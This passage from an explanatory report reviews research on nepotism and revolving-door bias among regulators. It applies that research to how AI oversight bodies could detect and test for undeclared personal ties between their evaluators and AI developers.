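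The best indirect evidence for an exchange is that relatives gained more when the official had more to offer. In Italy, the gains were larger for relatives of officials with regulatory power. In Ohio, the sons' gains in private business were concentrated in trade, finance, insurance and real estate, which local governments regulated through licensing, zoning and financial oversight. Qiu saw this as consistent with companies hiring sons to win favour with their fathers. But officials also get to know people in the industries they regulate, and could have heard about vacancies from them without promising anything in return.

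In a 2013 paper, Mario Amore and Morten Bennedsen studied how politically connected companies perform in Denmark. They used a reform that merged municipalities, which gave each local politician a larger one to govern. Companies with family ties to those politicians became more profitable. This answers the question about firms that the Italian paper left open, and suggests that family ties to politicians can raise profits even in one of the world's least corrupt countries.

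The Danish result does not show that companies gain by hiring officials' relatives, however. As Gagliarducci and Manacorda pointed out, studies of connected companies mostly concern shareholders, chief executives and board members. A politician whose sister runs a building company may look after its interests because it is the family's livelihood. If a large company gives the sister a junior job instead, its success makes little difference to her income, so the politician has less reason to help it. The result is more relevant to an AI start-up whose founder has a brother in government than to a developer with thousands of employees, one of whom is married to an inspector.

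### Relatives of regulators

The Danish, Italian, Philippine and Swedish studies are about politicians, and most of the local officials in Qiu's study were elected too. Regulators could be less likely than politicians to do favours because they seldom need campaign money or votes. But they could also be more likely to, because they often deal with the same few companies for years and make technical decisions that few outsiders can check.

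In *Connections over Competence*, Guo, Shi and Wen studied about 300 stock analysts who covered Chinese healthcare companies between 2012 and 2019. Most worked for state-owned brokerages, whose managers depend on the China Securities Regulatory Commission for promotion. The researchers suspected that managers were hiring regulators' relatives to advance their own careers. The researchers had no family records, so they used software to estimate from photographs how likely each analyst was to be related to one of the commission's leaders.

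The study measured the quality of analysts' research partly by how often their reports used specialist healthcare terms and how much an investor would have earned by following their recommendations. Over the whole period, analysts with higher kinship scores were not significantly worse on most measures, and they used more financial vocabulary than their colleagues. On this evidence alone, the relatives might have been competent.

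The case for favouritism depends on what happened in 2015, when an anti-corruption campaign reached the commission. Ten of its top officials left that year, including the chairman and three of the four vice-chairmen. If some analysts had owed their jobs to those officials, they now had to work harder or make way for better people. A difference-in-differences analysis compared analysts with higher and lower kinship scores before and after the purge. Those with higher scores improved more. Their reports became longer and contained more specialist terms, and their recommendations became more profitable. The result for specialist terms was only weakly significant, meaning that chance would produce a result that strong up to one time in ten even if the purge had made no difference.

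Promotions followed the same pattern. Before 2015, managers were more likely to be promoted if their brokerage employed analysts with higher kinship scores, but after 2015 there was no significant link. The authors believe managers had been giving jobs to regulators' relatives in exchange for promotions, and that investors got worse advice as a result.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. Facial resemblance is weak evidence of kinship. Average kinship scores were also about as high at private brokerages as at state-owned ones, even though the paper's explanation depends on promotions within the state system. The estimated effect on promotions is implausibly large. According to the paper, each extra percentage point on the kinship measure raised a manager's chance of promotion by about 2.5 percentage points. At that rate, a score ten points higher would more than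 double the average chance of 21 percent a year. After the purge, authorities accused 23 officials at 19 of the state-owned brokerages of misconduct, but charged none of them over the hiring of analysts.

Even if the Chinese study's findings are correct, the managers gained while their companies were left with weaker research. AI regulators in the United States or Europe do not decide who gets promoted at the companies they oversee, so they could not return a favour with a promotion. They could offer leniency, such as a slower investigation or a milder finding, but the study did not measure that.

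JPMorgan's records come a little closer to showing that a firm gained. The bank hired people referred by officials at more than ten government agencies, and the SEC found that bankers used these connections to help the bank and its clients deal with complicated regulations. One hire was the son of a deputy minister. According to a colleague's email, some of the managers who interviewed him in New York thought he was the worst candidate they had ever seen for the job. When his first contract was running out, a banker reported that the father had repeatedly offered to "go extra mile" for JPMorgan, and the bank gave the son another post. The SEC's order does not name any licence or ruling that the deputy minister provided in return.

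According to Qiu's summary of Riaño (2021), a study of Colombian civil servants, officials' promotions helped their more distant relatives within the bureaucracy but not their own children, because personnel audits covered only close family. The study looked at government jobs, so it does not show what companies gain. But it suggests that anyone looking for company favours might find them among distant relatives, since a company that wanted to please a regulator without attracting attention might do better to hire her cousin than her son.

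None of this research measures whether regulators treat a company more leniently when it employs their relatives. There is good evidence that politicians' relatives can gain, and some evidence that connected companies do. Nobody has directly tested whether either finding applies to AI regulators.

### AI companies and the families of people in office

The clearest AI case is Meta's appointment of Dina Powell McCormick as president and vice chairman in January 2026. She is married to Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania. Senators vote on laws that affect Meta's AI business and can question its executives at hearings, but they do not test its models or decide whether it has broken the rules.

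Hiring an official's relative does not by itself show a favour. Powell McCormick had been a partner at the investment bank Goldman Sachs and a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, so Meta had obvious reasons to hire her regardless of who her husband was. JPMorgan, by contrast, hired young people whom its own staff had judged unqualified. But even a company that hires someone for her qualifications may also hope that her marriage will be useful.

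US bribery law makes a similar distinction. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which JPMorgan broke, covers only foreign officials, but Congress modelled its test of corrupt intent on the law against bribing American ones. Weinstein, Meyer and colleagues (2016) explained in *U.S. Regulators Settle FCPA Enforcement Actions Based on Hiring Relatives* that prosecutors must prove that a company gave something of value in exchange for an official act, so hiring someone to create general goodwill is not enough. These lawyers thought that some of the JPMorgan emails looked more like attempts to build goodwill than like a bargain. They added that it is harder to show that a job benefits an official when the relative is a financially independent adult.

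A spouse's job is different because couples usually share what they earn. The shared income creates a conflict of interest even without a bargain, and bribery law does not address that conflict.

It would be hard to find out whether this appointment has changed the senator's conduct. A researcher could compare his votes before and after it with those of similar senators, as in the Italian study. But Congress votes on few bills that matter to Meta in particular, and one senator may change his mind for many reasons. Gagliarducci and Manacorda needed data on hundreds of thousands of politicians to detect a raw effect of about half a percent. For a single household, only evidence like JPMorgan's emails, which recorded what the company expected in return for the job, could show that a favour was part of the arrangement.

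## Whether better treatment reflects favouritism or competence

Suppose a regulator approves 80 percent of applications from companies with personal ties to its staff and 60 percent of those from other companies. Favouritism could explain the gap, but so could differences between the companies. The connected companies may be better, since a large developer with a good safety record attracts capable employees, some of them married to officials, and also deserves more approvals. They may also know the rules better, because a former official can tell her new employer what evidence the agency's reviewers look for.

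The timing of hires can also hide a favour. A company may look for someone with connections because it expects trouble, and its record may then look poor even if the connection helps. *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, by Emery and Faccio, found that US companies appointed more former officials from an agency after it had tightened the rules for their industry. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (Incerti, 2025) found that companies in Japan that hire retired civil servants are older and larger than other companies, earn less than half as much on their investments, and have about 12 times as much government debt but only six times as much private debt. A simple comparison of companies that hire officials with those that don't would confuse the effect of hiring with the effect of these other differences.

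### Comparing like with like

Researchers can adjust only for differences they can observe, such as a company's size. They can also adjust for too much, as *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) warns. For example, if an official inflates the paperwork score of a friend's company, a researcher who compares only companies with equal scores will miss part of the favouritism.

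A better method is to compare officials who handle similar cases. If an agency assigns applications at random, an official with a tie to a company will see the same mix of good and bad applications from it as colleagues who have no tie. The company's quality then cannot explain why she approves more of them. She might be lenient with everyone, so the researcher also has to check how she treats companies she has no tie to.

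Another method is to follow the same official before and after a tie begins or ends. Suppose an inspector treated a developer just as her colleagues did until her brother joined it, became more lenient while he worked there, and went back to normal when he left. Neither her character nor the developer's long-standing quality would explain that pattern. But as in the difference-in-differences studies of politicians' relatives, something else may have changed at the same time. The developer might have hired the brother during an expansion that also improved its safety team.

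### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, a way to detect discrimination by looking at how approved cases turn out instead of how often officials approve them. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give the example of a bank whose minority borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers. This suggests that the bank lends only to exceptionally qualified minority applicants. The same reasoning applies to personal ties. If officials approve connected companies too easily, those companies' approved cases should turn out worse than other companies' do.

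The table below uses invented numbers. In each scenario, connected developers submit 100 AI models and unconnected developers submit another 100. An official should approve only models with less than a 10 percent chance of causing a serious incident. Half of each group's models meet that standard, and the rest have a 20 percent chance of causing such an incident.

| Scenario | Developers | Models approved, by risk | Expected incidents | Incident rate |
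|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism that the test finds | Unconnected | 50 at 4% | 2 | 4% |
| | Connected | 50 at 4% and 30 at 20% | 8 | 10% |
| No favouritism, but a false alarm | Unconnected | 50 at 2% | 1 | 2% |
| | Connected | 50 at 8% | 4 | 8% |
| Favouritism that the test misses | Unconnected | 50 at 8% | 4 | 8% |
| | Connected | 50 at 2% and 10 at 20% | 3 | 5% |

In the first scenario, the official approves 30 dangerous models from connected developers, and their incident rate reveals her favouritism. In the second, she applies the same rule to everyone but looks biased because the connected developers' acceptable models happen to be riskier than other developers'. In the last, she approves ten models from connected developers that she should have rejected, but nobody notices because those developers' other models are safe enough to keep their average incident rate low.

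Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. Favouritism affects the cases near the cut-off, but the test compares averages over all approved cases. Simoiu and colleagues found that the problem produced misleading results in data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. To address it, their threshold test estimates both the spread of risk in each group and the cut-off that officials apply to it, which requires a lot of data. Random assignment deals with much of the problem more simply, because officials with and without a tie then judge the same mix of cases.

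### Officials who may want a job

The United States Patent and Trademark Office is a nearly ideal setting for these tests. It sorts applications by technology and then assigns them roughly at random to specialist examiners, whose supervisors usually approve their decisions. Many examiners later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links about a million decisions to the examiners' later jobs.

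One study found that patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. The lowest estimate comes from the strictest comparison, which accounts for each examiner's general leniency and each firm's general success. Examiners normally make applicants narrow a patent by adding qualifications, which lengthens its broadest claim by about 65 words, but their future employers had to add 11 to 14 fewer words.

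Tabakovic and Wollmann made several checks that count against an innocent explanation for the higher grant rate, in which an examiner grants a firm's excellent applications on their merits and then applies to work there because she was impressed. Examiners were also more lenient toward firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, where they might have hoped to work but never did. The leniency toward future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years when the private sector was hiring strongly and 7.4 points when it was not. Examiners who later left for law firms, unlike those who stayed at the patent office, also granted more patents to firms near their old university, and people often look for jobs near where they studied. Since examiners had chosen their universities before they saw any applications, a firm's good work could not have caused that preference.

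The outcome test also suggests favouritism. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality. The comparison accounted for differences between firms, and because applications were assigned to examiners almost at random, it is unlikely that these examiners received a firm's weaker applications.

Yet patents granted by examiners who later left for law firms received 6 to 9 percent more citations overall than their colleagues' patents. These examiners may have been better than average at their work except when a possible employer was involved. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore did not recommend restricting later jobs, because restrictions might keep good people out of the patent office. They also stressed that their results could arise without any secret agreement. An examiner may simply avoid annoying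 someone she is about to ask for a job.

Other research suggests that toughness can help an official's career. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann's summary, deHaan et al. (2015) found that law firms that defended companies against the SEC tended to hire its harsher trial lawyers. But this finding concerns how tough the lawyers were in general, and they could still have been lenient with a particular firm's clients. Emery and Faccio describe a study of 245 analysts at the credit-rating agency Moody's, which found that investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts, but that an analyst who had been lenient toward a particular bank had a better chance of a job there.

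### Loyalty to a former employer

The accountants who check companies' financial statements at the SEC had less reason to be lenient than the patent examiners, who had something to gain. Most of these accountants used to work for one of the four big accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit most public companies. They often review statements that their old firm has audited, but they are not judging the firm itself and no longer have a financial interest in it.

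Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, obtained the career histories of more than 250 of these accountants through freedom-of-information requests and studied over 19,000 reviews. They counted how often review teams caught the errors in statements that companies later had to correct. Teams that included a former employee of the auditor were about 30 percent less likely to catch them. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* reports a wider gap from the published version of the study, in which connected teams caught 16 to 19 percent of errors, depending on team size, and other teams caught 32 percent. This gap may be wider partly because the 30 percent estimate adjusts for differences between the reviews.

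Connected reviewers asked fewer questions about the parts of the statements that proved wrong. When they did ask, the company was less likely to make a correction. If their background mainly gave them expertise, they should have done better than their colleagues, since a former Deloitte accountant knows how a Deloitte audit can go wrong.

Former staff of all four firms were less strict when reviewing their old firm. One possible defence is that they knew it did good work. That might be reasonable for one of the firms, but the reviewers cannot all have been right that their own old firm was the most careful.

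The bias was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then began to fade. It was also weaker among reviewers who had worked elsewhere between the accounting firm and the SEC. Toynbee's explanation, published by the McCombs School of Business, is that old professional identities weaken as new norms take hold. She suspects the bias is unconscious.

The study is limited because it covers only errors that somebody eventually found and because the SEC does not assign its reviews at random. New reviewers had a 3 percent chance of getting a company that their former employer had audited, and that chance rose to 25 percent in their second year.

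Experience in an industry can also make a regulator more active. Blann (2023), in *Does the Financial Experience of SEC Regional Directors Impact SEC Investigations?*, found that regional directors with practical experience in finance opened 62 percent more investigations, or four to five more per office each year. This does not contradict the study of reviewers, because Blann measured how much the directors investigated overall, not how they treated their former employers. The same director could be strict with most companies and lenient with a former employer.

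### Officials who have already moved to a company

A company that hires a former regulator may gain from her skill or from her friends at the agency. Shive and Forster, in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, favoured skill, partly because financial companies became safer after such hires. In the following quarter, share-price swings unrelated to the wider market shrank by about 7.5 percent of their average size, and the company relied less on debt. No such change followed when the new executive had no regulatory experience or came from an agency that did not oversee the company. A company that had hired a former official for protection from its regulator would have had little reason to become more cautious.

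Shive and Forster also found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. But they could count only enforcement that the agencies made public, and bank supervisors do much of their work in private. They concluded only that any exchange of favours was "not flagrant".

Emery and Faccio used timing to separate the explanations. They examined the careers of about 420,000 people in senior posts at nearly 13,000 US companies, and the contracts that 187 federal agencies awarded from 2000 to 2018. If a job rewards past favours, the company should win more contracts before the official arrives. If the company hires the official for their knowledge, it should win more afterwards.

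Most of the increase came after the appointment. When a company appointed someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its yearly chance of winning a contract from that agency rose by 74 to 87 percent, compared with three or more years before the appointment. Officials who had left their agencies longer ago brought no such gain. The chance also rose in the year before the appointment, as would be expected if favours were being exchanged. But this earlier rise was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared these companies with similar ones that had made no such hire. There was also no such rise for presidential appointees who moved just after an election, although they had the most power to grant favours.

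Emery and Faccio concluded that companies hire former officials mainly for their knowledge, but they counted personal connections as part of that knowledge. A company would win more contracts after hiring a former official whether she wrote better bids or phoned her old colleagues. The timing test is therefore good evidence that the jobs were not usually rewards for past favours, but it cannot show whether people still at the agency were doing favours for a friend.

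The contracts also became more expensive. Companies with a recent former official renegotiated 2.1 percent of their contracts to a higher price, compared with 0.86 percent at other companies, and their price increases were larger. Emery and Faccio put the extra cost to the government at $27.5 billion. The increases were concentrated in simple fixed-price contracts, so the companies had not just hired help for unusually complicated projects. In a later summary for ProMarket, they suggested that a former official's knowledge could help a company bid low and raise the price later, which would be a kind of competence that costs taxpayers money.

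According to George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024), former audit regulators may improve the work of the accounting firms that hire them. But they can also pass on information that a company should never have. In one scandal, former employees of the US audit watchdog who had moved to KPMG tipped the firm off about upcoming inspections.

Japan is a useful place to separate skill from connections, because its civil servants are usually generalists with less technical expertise to offer employers. Incerti used records of the first job that every retiring official took between 2009 and 2019, and compared companies that hired one with similar companies that did not. The hiring companies' government loans rose by about 3 billion yen in the second and third years and returned to normal by the fifth. Hires from the finance and economy ministries, which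 have the most influence over government lending, accounted for the increase.

Private lenders did not lend these companies more, which they might have done if the new recruit had made the company a better borrower. Businesspeople and officials whom Incerti interviewed often said that former bureaucrats were valuable for their connections, not for technical or managerial skill. The loan result is somewhat fragile, though, because the overall effect was no longer statistically significant when Incerti matched companies on two years of earlier data instead of one. For hires from the two powerful ministries, the effect remained significant only in the year of the hire.

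About half of the officials went to nonprofits and public corporations, and many of those nonprofits depend on government money. For a nonprofit, having a former official as a director was worth roughly 50 million yen in extra contract value. Incerti also looked at the first digits of the contract prices. In many sets of financial figures, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common, a pattern called Benford's law that accountants use to look for fraud. Prices from competitive bidding fit this pattern closely, but prices negotiated by nonprofits with former officials did not. Incerti took this as a sign that ministries had not bargained hard. Standard fees or price limits could also distort the digits, so this is weaker evidence than the contract values.

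### Families who work in the same place

The best evidence for telling family favouritism from coincidence comes from Colombia, although it concerns jobs inside the government. Colombian civil servants must declare their parents, children and spouses in confidential records. *Bureaucratic Nepotism* (Riaño, 2021) used these declarations to reconstruct the extended families of more than a million public employees. About 38 percent had a relative in public service, and 11 percent had one in the same agency.

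Those numbers alone do not prove favouritism, because people meet their partners at work and relatives may join the same institution for many reasons, as Riaño explained in VoxDev's *Bureaucratic nepotism* (2023). Riaño therefore compared the same workers before and after a relative became a senior manager or adviser. They became 40 percent more likely to be promoted, compared with the average, and earned 2 to 5 percent more. These gains disappeared when the relative left the senior post. Shared talent could explain why several members of a family do well, but not why a worker's gains last only while a relative holds a senior post.

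Managers might still have had a good reason to promote relatives, whose abilities they knew better than a stranger's. To test this, Riaño compared promoted workers with colleagues at the same level in the same agency who were passed over. The promoted workers normally had more education, more public-sector experience and fewer records of misconduct, but these advantages disappeared or reversed when the promoted worker was related to a top official. Managers may have seen some ability in these relatives that the records did not capture, but it would have had to make up for weaker recorded qualifications.

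### From former colleagues to relatives

Without direct evidence about regulators' relatives, the study of SEC reviewers is probably the best guide. If accountants go easier on the clients of a firm they have left, an official whose husband still works for a developer has at least as much reason to be loyal. The reviewers' bias faded with time, but bias from a family tie may not, because a marriage and the income that comes with it may last for decades, while a professional identity can weaken after a few years in a new job.

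The patent results depend on the examiners' hopes for their own careers. An official may be just as anxious about her daughter's career, but nobody has measured whether officials bend the rules as much for a relative's job as for their own. The examiners' behaviour suggests a way to find out. If the daughter's prospects matter, her mother should be more lenient towards a company when it is hiring and the daughter is looking for work.

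The argument from expertise applies least well to family ties, because an official learns much less by being married to an engineer than by having worked as one. If she treats her husband's employer better than her colleagues do, skill is a less likely explanation than it would be for a former employee. She may, however, know from her husband that the company's safety work is better than its documents show. If so, the models she approves should cause no more trouble than those her colleagues approve, and an outcome test could check this.

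### The records an AI regulator or evaluator would need

To run these tests, an AI regulator or third-party evaluator would need to record, for each assessment, who was available, who got the work and why. If several people are qualified, choosing among them by lot takes little effort and makes later comparisons much more reliable. The organisation would also need confidential records of staff members' ties, including when each tie began and ended, because an analysis like Riaño's in Colombia requires those dates.

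The body should also keep every draft of its findings, along with its questions to the developer and the answers it received. A connected evaluator might leave out a question, accept a weak answer or soften a conclusion, and much of this would not appear in the final report. The SEC study could detect the first two because it used a record of the reviewers' comments. Drafts would show whether the evaluator or her manager had softened a finding.

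Finally, the body would need to know how its decisions turned out. Later incidents are the nearest equivalent to the corrected financial statements in the SEC study, but a poorer measure. A popular model will cause more incidents than an obscure one simply because more people use it. Developers may learn of incidents first and have reasons not to report them. If a regulator blocks a model's release, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm. A second team could instead re-test a random sample of models without knowing what the first team found.

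Even with perfect records, there may be too few cases. Suppose connected AI evaluators caught 16 percent of serious flaws and others caught 32 percent, a gap about as wide as the one at the SEC. A researcher would need roughly 110 flawed cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A smaller gap would require many more. The patent study had a million decisions, while an evaluator may complete only a few dozen assessments a year, and not all of them will involve a serious flaw.

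The small number of developers is a separate problem. If an agency oversees five companies and its staff have relatives at only one of them, any difference in treatment could be due to something else about that company. Further assessments of the same five would do little to help. Oversight bodies could pool their records, although they would have to agree on what counts as a tie and as a serious flaw. They could also have a connected and an unconnected evaluator assess the same model and draft their findings separately. One such comparison could not prove bias, because honest experts often disagree, but it would show which problems the connected evaluator had left out while there was still time to ask her about them.

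## Whether undeclared ties can be detected

An oversight body's record of its staff's personal ties contains only what somebody has reported, and an official who favours her brother's employer has a reason to leave him out. The body can look for undeclared ties in government registers, names, photographs and company files. These searches find some close relatives, but also many unrelated people. Friendships and romances usually become known only when someone discloses them or a court orders people to hand over their messages.

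### Family, company and payroll records

The most reliable searches use government records of births and marriages. An investigator starts with a list of overseers and a list of the company's staff, each with identity numbers or at least full names and dates of birth. Birth records link each person to their parents, so people who share a parent are siblings, and people whose parents are siblings are cousins. Marriage records add spouses and in-laws. The investigator then checks whether anyone in an overseer's family is on the company's list.

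Searching government records for undeclared family ties works only where the government keeps those records centrally and lets the oversight body search them. The United States has no national population register, and its states and counties keep their own birth and marriage records. AI companies also recruit worldwide, so the record that links an engineer to her brother may be in another country, such as China or India.

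Finding out where relatives work is a separate problem. Company registers usually name owners and directors but not ordinary employees, so they would miss an inspector's husband who trains models for a developer. Payroll or social security records would include him, but governments tightly restrict access to them. Gagliarducci and Manacorda had to use such records in a secure laboratory for their study of Italian politicians' families.

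Company records are more useful when money reaches a relative through a business. In *Organized crime behavior of shell-company networks in procurement*, Nicolás-Carlock and Luna-Pla (2023) studied 228 shell companies that had received about $49 million from public bodies in two Mexican states. They linked any two companies that shared an owner, manager or legal representative. Journalists and a citizens' anti-corruption committee had already exposed the companies, so the study supports using records to map a known scheme more than to find a new one. The same approach could show that an evaluator's sister owns a consultancy that works for a developer, if she registered it in her own name.

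An official's declaration makes the search easier because it supplies names to check. If she writes that her husband is unemployed and payroll records show that he works for an AI developer, the investigator has a clear contradiction. If she leaves him out, the investigator has to learn of the marriage from another source.

### Romania's checks on public contracts

Since June 2017, Romania's National Integrity Agency (ANI) has run software called PREVENT, which looks for conflicts of interest in public contracts before they are awarded. ANI's *Rezultatele sistemului PREVENT în trimestrul IV și în anul 2025* (2026) describes the procedure. An official at the public body fills in an electronic form about the contract. The software combines the form with the population and trade registers to find relationships between people at the public body and people at the bidding companies. If there may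 be a conflict, ANI sends a warning, and the head of the public body has to remove the cause. ANI starts a formal investigation only if nobody does so.

By the end of 2025, ANI had checked 148,706 procurement procedures and issued 230 warnings, on purchases worth about €2 billion. By its account, the public bodies solved the problem in about 99 percent of cases, and it had to open formal investigations in only two. Checking early lets the public body deal with a conflict before the decision, so nobody has to prove a favour.

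ANI's *Raport anual 2025* (2026) indicates how much searching each warning requires. In 2025 the checks covered 59,401 officials and panel members at 2,255 public bodies, and 16,007 companies. They identified 297,014 relationships between people, and ANI issued 15 warnings. Some of those relationships were probably between two officials or two people at the same company, and most of the rest had no bearing on a contract.

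Warnings have become much rarer, from one for every 173 procedures in 2018 to one for every 1,073 in 2025. ANI believes that public bodies have learned to prevent conflicts. However, six of the 15 warnings in 2025 went to bodies it had warned in earlier years, though a body that awards many contracts is likely to get more than one. The rate would also have fallen if officials had learned to hide their ties or if the software had got worse at finding them. ANI's *Factual Findings Report* (2025), an outside audit, concluded that PREVENT was not working at full capacity. The databases it relied on were not always available or sufficient, and staff had to search several of them separately. ANI planned to finish an upgrade in May 2026.

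ANI has had more trouble checking the declarations that officials file about their assets and interests. At the end of 2024 it had 22 inspectors for this work, with an average of 151 cases each. Most of the cases it resolved in 2023 were about minor breaches such as late filing, for which an official could pay as little as 25 lei (about €5). A newer platform generates alerts automatically, and ANI reports that 21 people were found to hold posts that the law does not let them combine, 15 of whom lost their jobs. GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, wants to see how well the platform performs before it considers its recommendation fulfilled. Incompatible posts are also easier to find than an undeclared relative, because both employers know they employ the person.

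An AI safety board could copy the most useful part of PREVENT by listing, for each assessment, its own reviewers and the developer's staff who worked on the model. The board would then have a short list of people to check and a reason to check them.

### Matching surnames

Researchers who have no family records often look for people with the same surname. Abramo, D'Angelo and Rosati (2015), in *The determinants of academic career advancement*, used this method on 1,979 assistant professors in Italy who had applied for promotion. They searched each candidate's university for a full professor with the same surname. They ignored the 500 most common surnames in Italy and the 20 most common in the university's region, because two people called Rossi are probably not related. That left 81 candidates with a possible parent on the faculty. The researchers acknowledged that the pairs might be cousins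 or unrelated, and that the method missed most ties through mothers.

Gagliarducci and Manacorda had even less information, because they knew each worker's surname only as a code made from its first three consonants. About 500,000 Italian surnames reduce to fewer than 10,000 of these codes, and an average person shares a code with about 79,000 others. Matching on municipality of birth as well lowers that number to about 373. The researchers also excluded workers whose code occurred at least 1,000 times in their birthplace, about 12 percent of the sample.

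Most of the remaining matches were still false. The researchers could not tell which ones, but they could estimate how far the errors had diluted their result. They did this with a correction factor:

*k* = 1 − (share of unmatched people who are relatives) − (share of matched people who are not relatives)

The share of unmatched people who are relatives is almost zero, because nobody has more than a few close relatives among millions of people. So *k* is roughly the share of matched people who are relatives. To estimate it, the researchers used tax records to count the people with each code in each town. They then simulated family trees, which gave a typical person about 2.5 close blood relatives with the same surname and birthplace. Comparing the two numbers across the whole sample gave an average *k* of 0.16, and the researchers divided their raw estimate by this figure.

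The correction can fix an average, but it cannot identify the real relatives. It also doesn't show how many ties the method misses. According to the same simulation, a typical person has about six close blood relatives born in the same municipality, so matching by surname misses more than half of them, even before counting spouses and in-laws. The missed ties have little effect on the estimated average, but they matter a lot to someone looking for one particular hidden tie.

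Surname matching also works much better in some countries than in others. Gagliarducci and Manacorda cite a count of only about 7,000 surnames in China. An AI oversight body that relied on this method would wrongly flag many more people with Chinese surnames than with Italian ones.

### Scoring faces

Guo and colleagues used a kinship-prediction program to estimate which Chinese stock analysts were related to regulators. They trained it on photographs of 310 Chinese parents and children. The analysts' pictures came mainly from the website where they must register, and the regulators' from the securities commission's annual reports. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and for some of their analysis the researchers treated analysts who scored 0.7 or more as connected.

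These scores cannot be taken literally. The average was 0.633, which would mean that nearly two-thirds of the analysts were related to the commission's leaders. Even with the cut-off at 0.7, 400 of the 956 yearly observations (42 percent) counted as connected, and the families of a few senior officials are unlikely to have supplied that large a share of the healthcare analysts in the sample. At best, the scores rank people roughly by how likely they are to be relatives. Some of the errors may average out in a large sample, leaving a real difference between groups visible, but for an individual analyst, a score of 0.8 might only mean that he resembles a regulator.

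Face scoring also does not help detect marriages, since spouses are not usually blood relatives. It is a serious intrusion as well. The analysts' photographs were public because they had to register for their jobs, but they had not agreed to let anyone investigate their parentage. A scan could suggest that a man's legal father is not his biological one, and someone with a misleading score might have to reveal more about his family to clear his name. An oversight body that can ask its staff about their relatives has no good reason to scan their faces.

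### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a very accurate matching program produces mostly false alarms if real ties are rare. In an invented example, an oversight body checks its 200 overseers against a developer's 6,000 staff. Of the 1.2 million possible pairs, eight have real ties. The program finds six of the eight but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 unrelated pairs, which adds about 120 false alarms.

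| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ties | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Unrelated pairs | 120 | 1,199,872 | 1,199,992 |
| All pairs | 126 | 1,199,874 | 1,200,000 |

Only six of the 126 flags are correct, less than 5 percent. If the false flags fall at random, about 90 of the 200 overseers will get at least one. A manager who treated a flag as evidence of dishonesty would suspect almost half of her staff and still not know about the two people whose ties the program missed.

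Checking fewer people reduces the work but does not make the flags more accurate. If the body checked only the ten overseers assessing this developer, it could expect about six false flags instead of 120, but the expected number of real ties would fall in the same proportion. A second, independent source of evidence helps much more. Suppose a check of birth records clears 95 percent of the 120 false flags but also wrongly clears one of the six real ties. That leaves six false flags and five correct ones, so almost half of the flags are now correct.

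The body should therefore respond to a flag by asking the overseer whether she is related to the person the program has named. An ethics officer could ask her in private, and delete the flag if she is not. The officer should not tell her manager or the developer in the meantime. If she says yes, her answer shows that a tie exists, but not that she did anyone a favour. She may have forgotten the tie or not known she had to declare it. Only a denial that contradicts good evidence, such as a marriage certificate, would justify a formal investigation. Romania uses its warnings in a similar way, to ask a public body to deal with a possible conflict without accusing anyone of corruption.

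An oversight body can also estimate how much its program misses by testing it on ties that staff have declared. If the program finds only half of those, it will probably find no more than half of the hidden ones, since people who conceal a relationship may also avoid leaving records of it.

### Company files and people who know

An audit of a company's hiring can reveal information that no register contains. The auditor needs to know who recommended each candidate, how the candidate did in interviews, and what managers wrote to one another about the hire. Suspicious signs include a job for someone the interviewers had rejected, or an offer made shortly before an official's decision. In an extreme case, JPMorgan kept a spreadsheet that tracked referral hires and revenue. But the SEC had legal powers to investigate the bank, whereas a third-party evaluator sees only what the developer agrees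 to show it. An audit of referrals would also miss ties formed after hiring, such as when an engineer hired on merit later marries an inspector.

A less intrusive option is for the developer to ask its staff whether they have relatives at the oversight body, and for the body to ask its staff about relatives at the developer. A tie would then stay hidden only if both people kept quiet. Comparing the two lists would also give a rough estimate of how many ties neither side declared. Suppose overseers declare six ties, the developer's staff declare five, and three are on both lists. The developer's staff have then declared half of the overseers' six ties. If they declared the same share of all ties, there are about ten in total, and two are on neither list. This estimate is probably too low, because a couple who want to hide their relationship are likely to agree that neither will declare it.

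Colleagues may know about a relationship long before any official does. ANI also takes reports from whistleblowers, and in 2025 it received 167 about all kinds of wrongdoing. Whistleblowing can work without a database, but it depends on somebody who knows about the relationship, is willing to speak and trusts the organisation to protect them. Some reports will be gossip or attempts to settle a score, so they need the same careful checking as a computer's flags.

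Journalists have exposed ties that institutions missed, as Business Insider did in the Zilis case. They can do more when they can compare what they see with official records. According to Bursa's *Citizen control over corruption was amputated by the Constitutional Court*, several convictions of Romanian politicians began with press reports about differences between their declared and actual assets. But reporters tend to follow famous people and are unlikely to investigate a junior evaluator's marriage.

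Court discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit has to give the other relevant documents, can turn up private messages that nobody could otherwise demand, such as those between Zilis and Musk. But it can't serve as a routine check, because it happens only when somebody sues, often years after the decisions in question, and the lawyers look for whatever helps their client.

### Romances, friendships and shared homes

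Register and name searches can find relatives because family ties leave official records. Two people who are dating usually have different surnames, no common ancestors and no legal relationship. If they marry or have a child, a register may record it, but that could be years after the tie began to matter. Friendships may never appear in any official record. In countries that register where everyone lives, two people who live together may be listed at the same address, but so may two tenants who hardly speak to each other. In other countries, an investigator would need leases or utility bills, which landlords and companies will not normally hand over.

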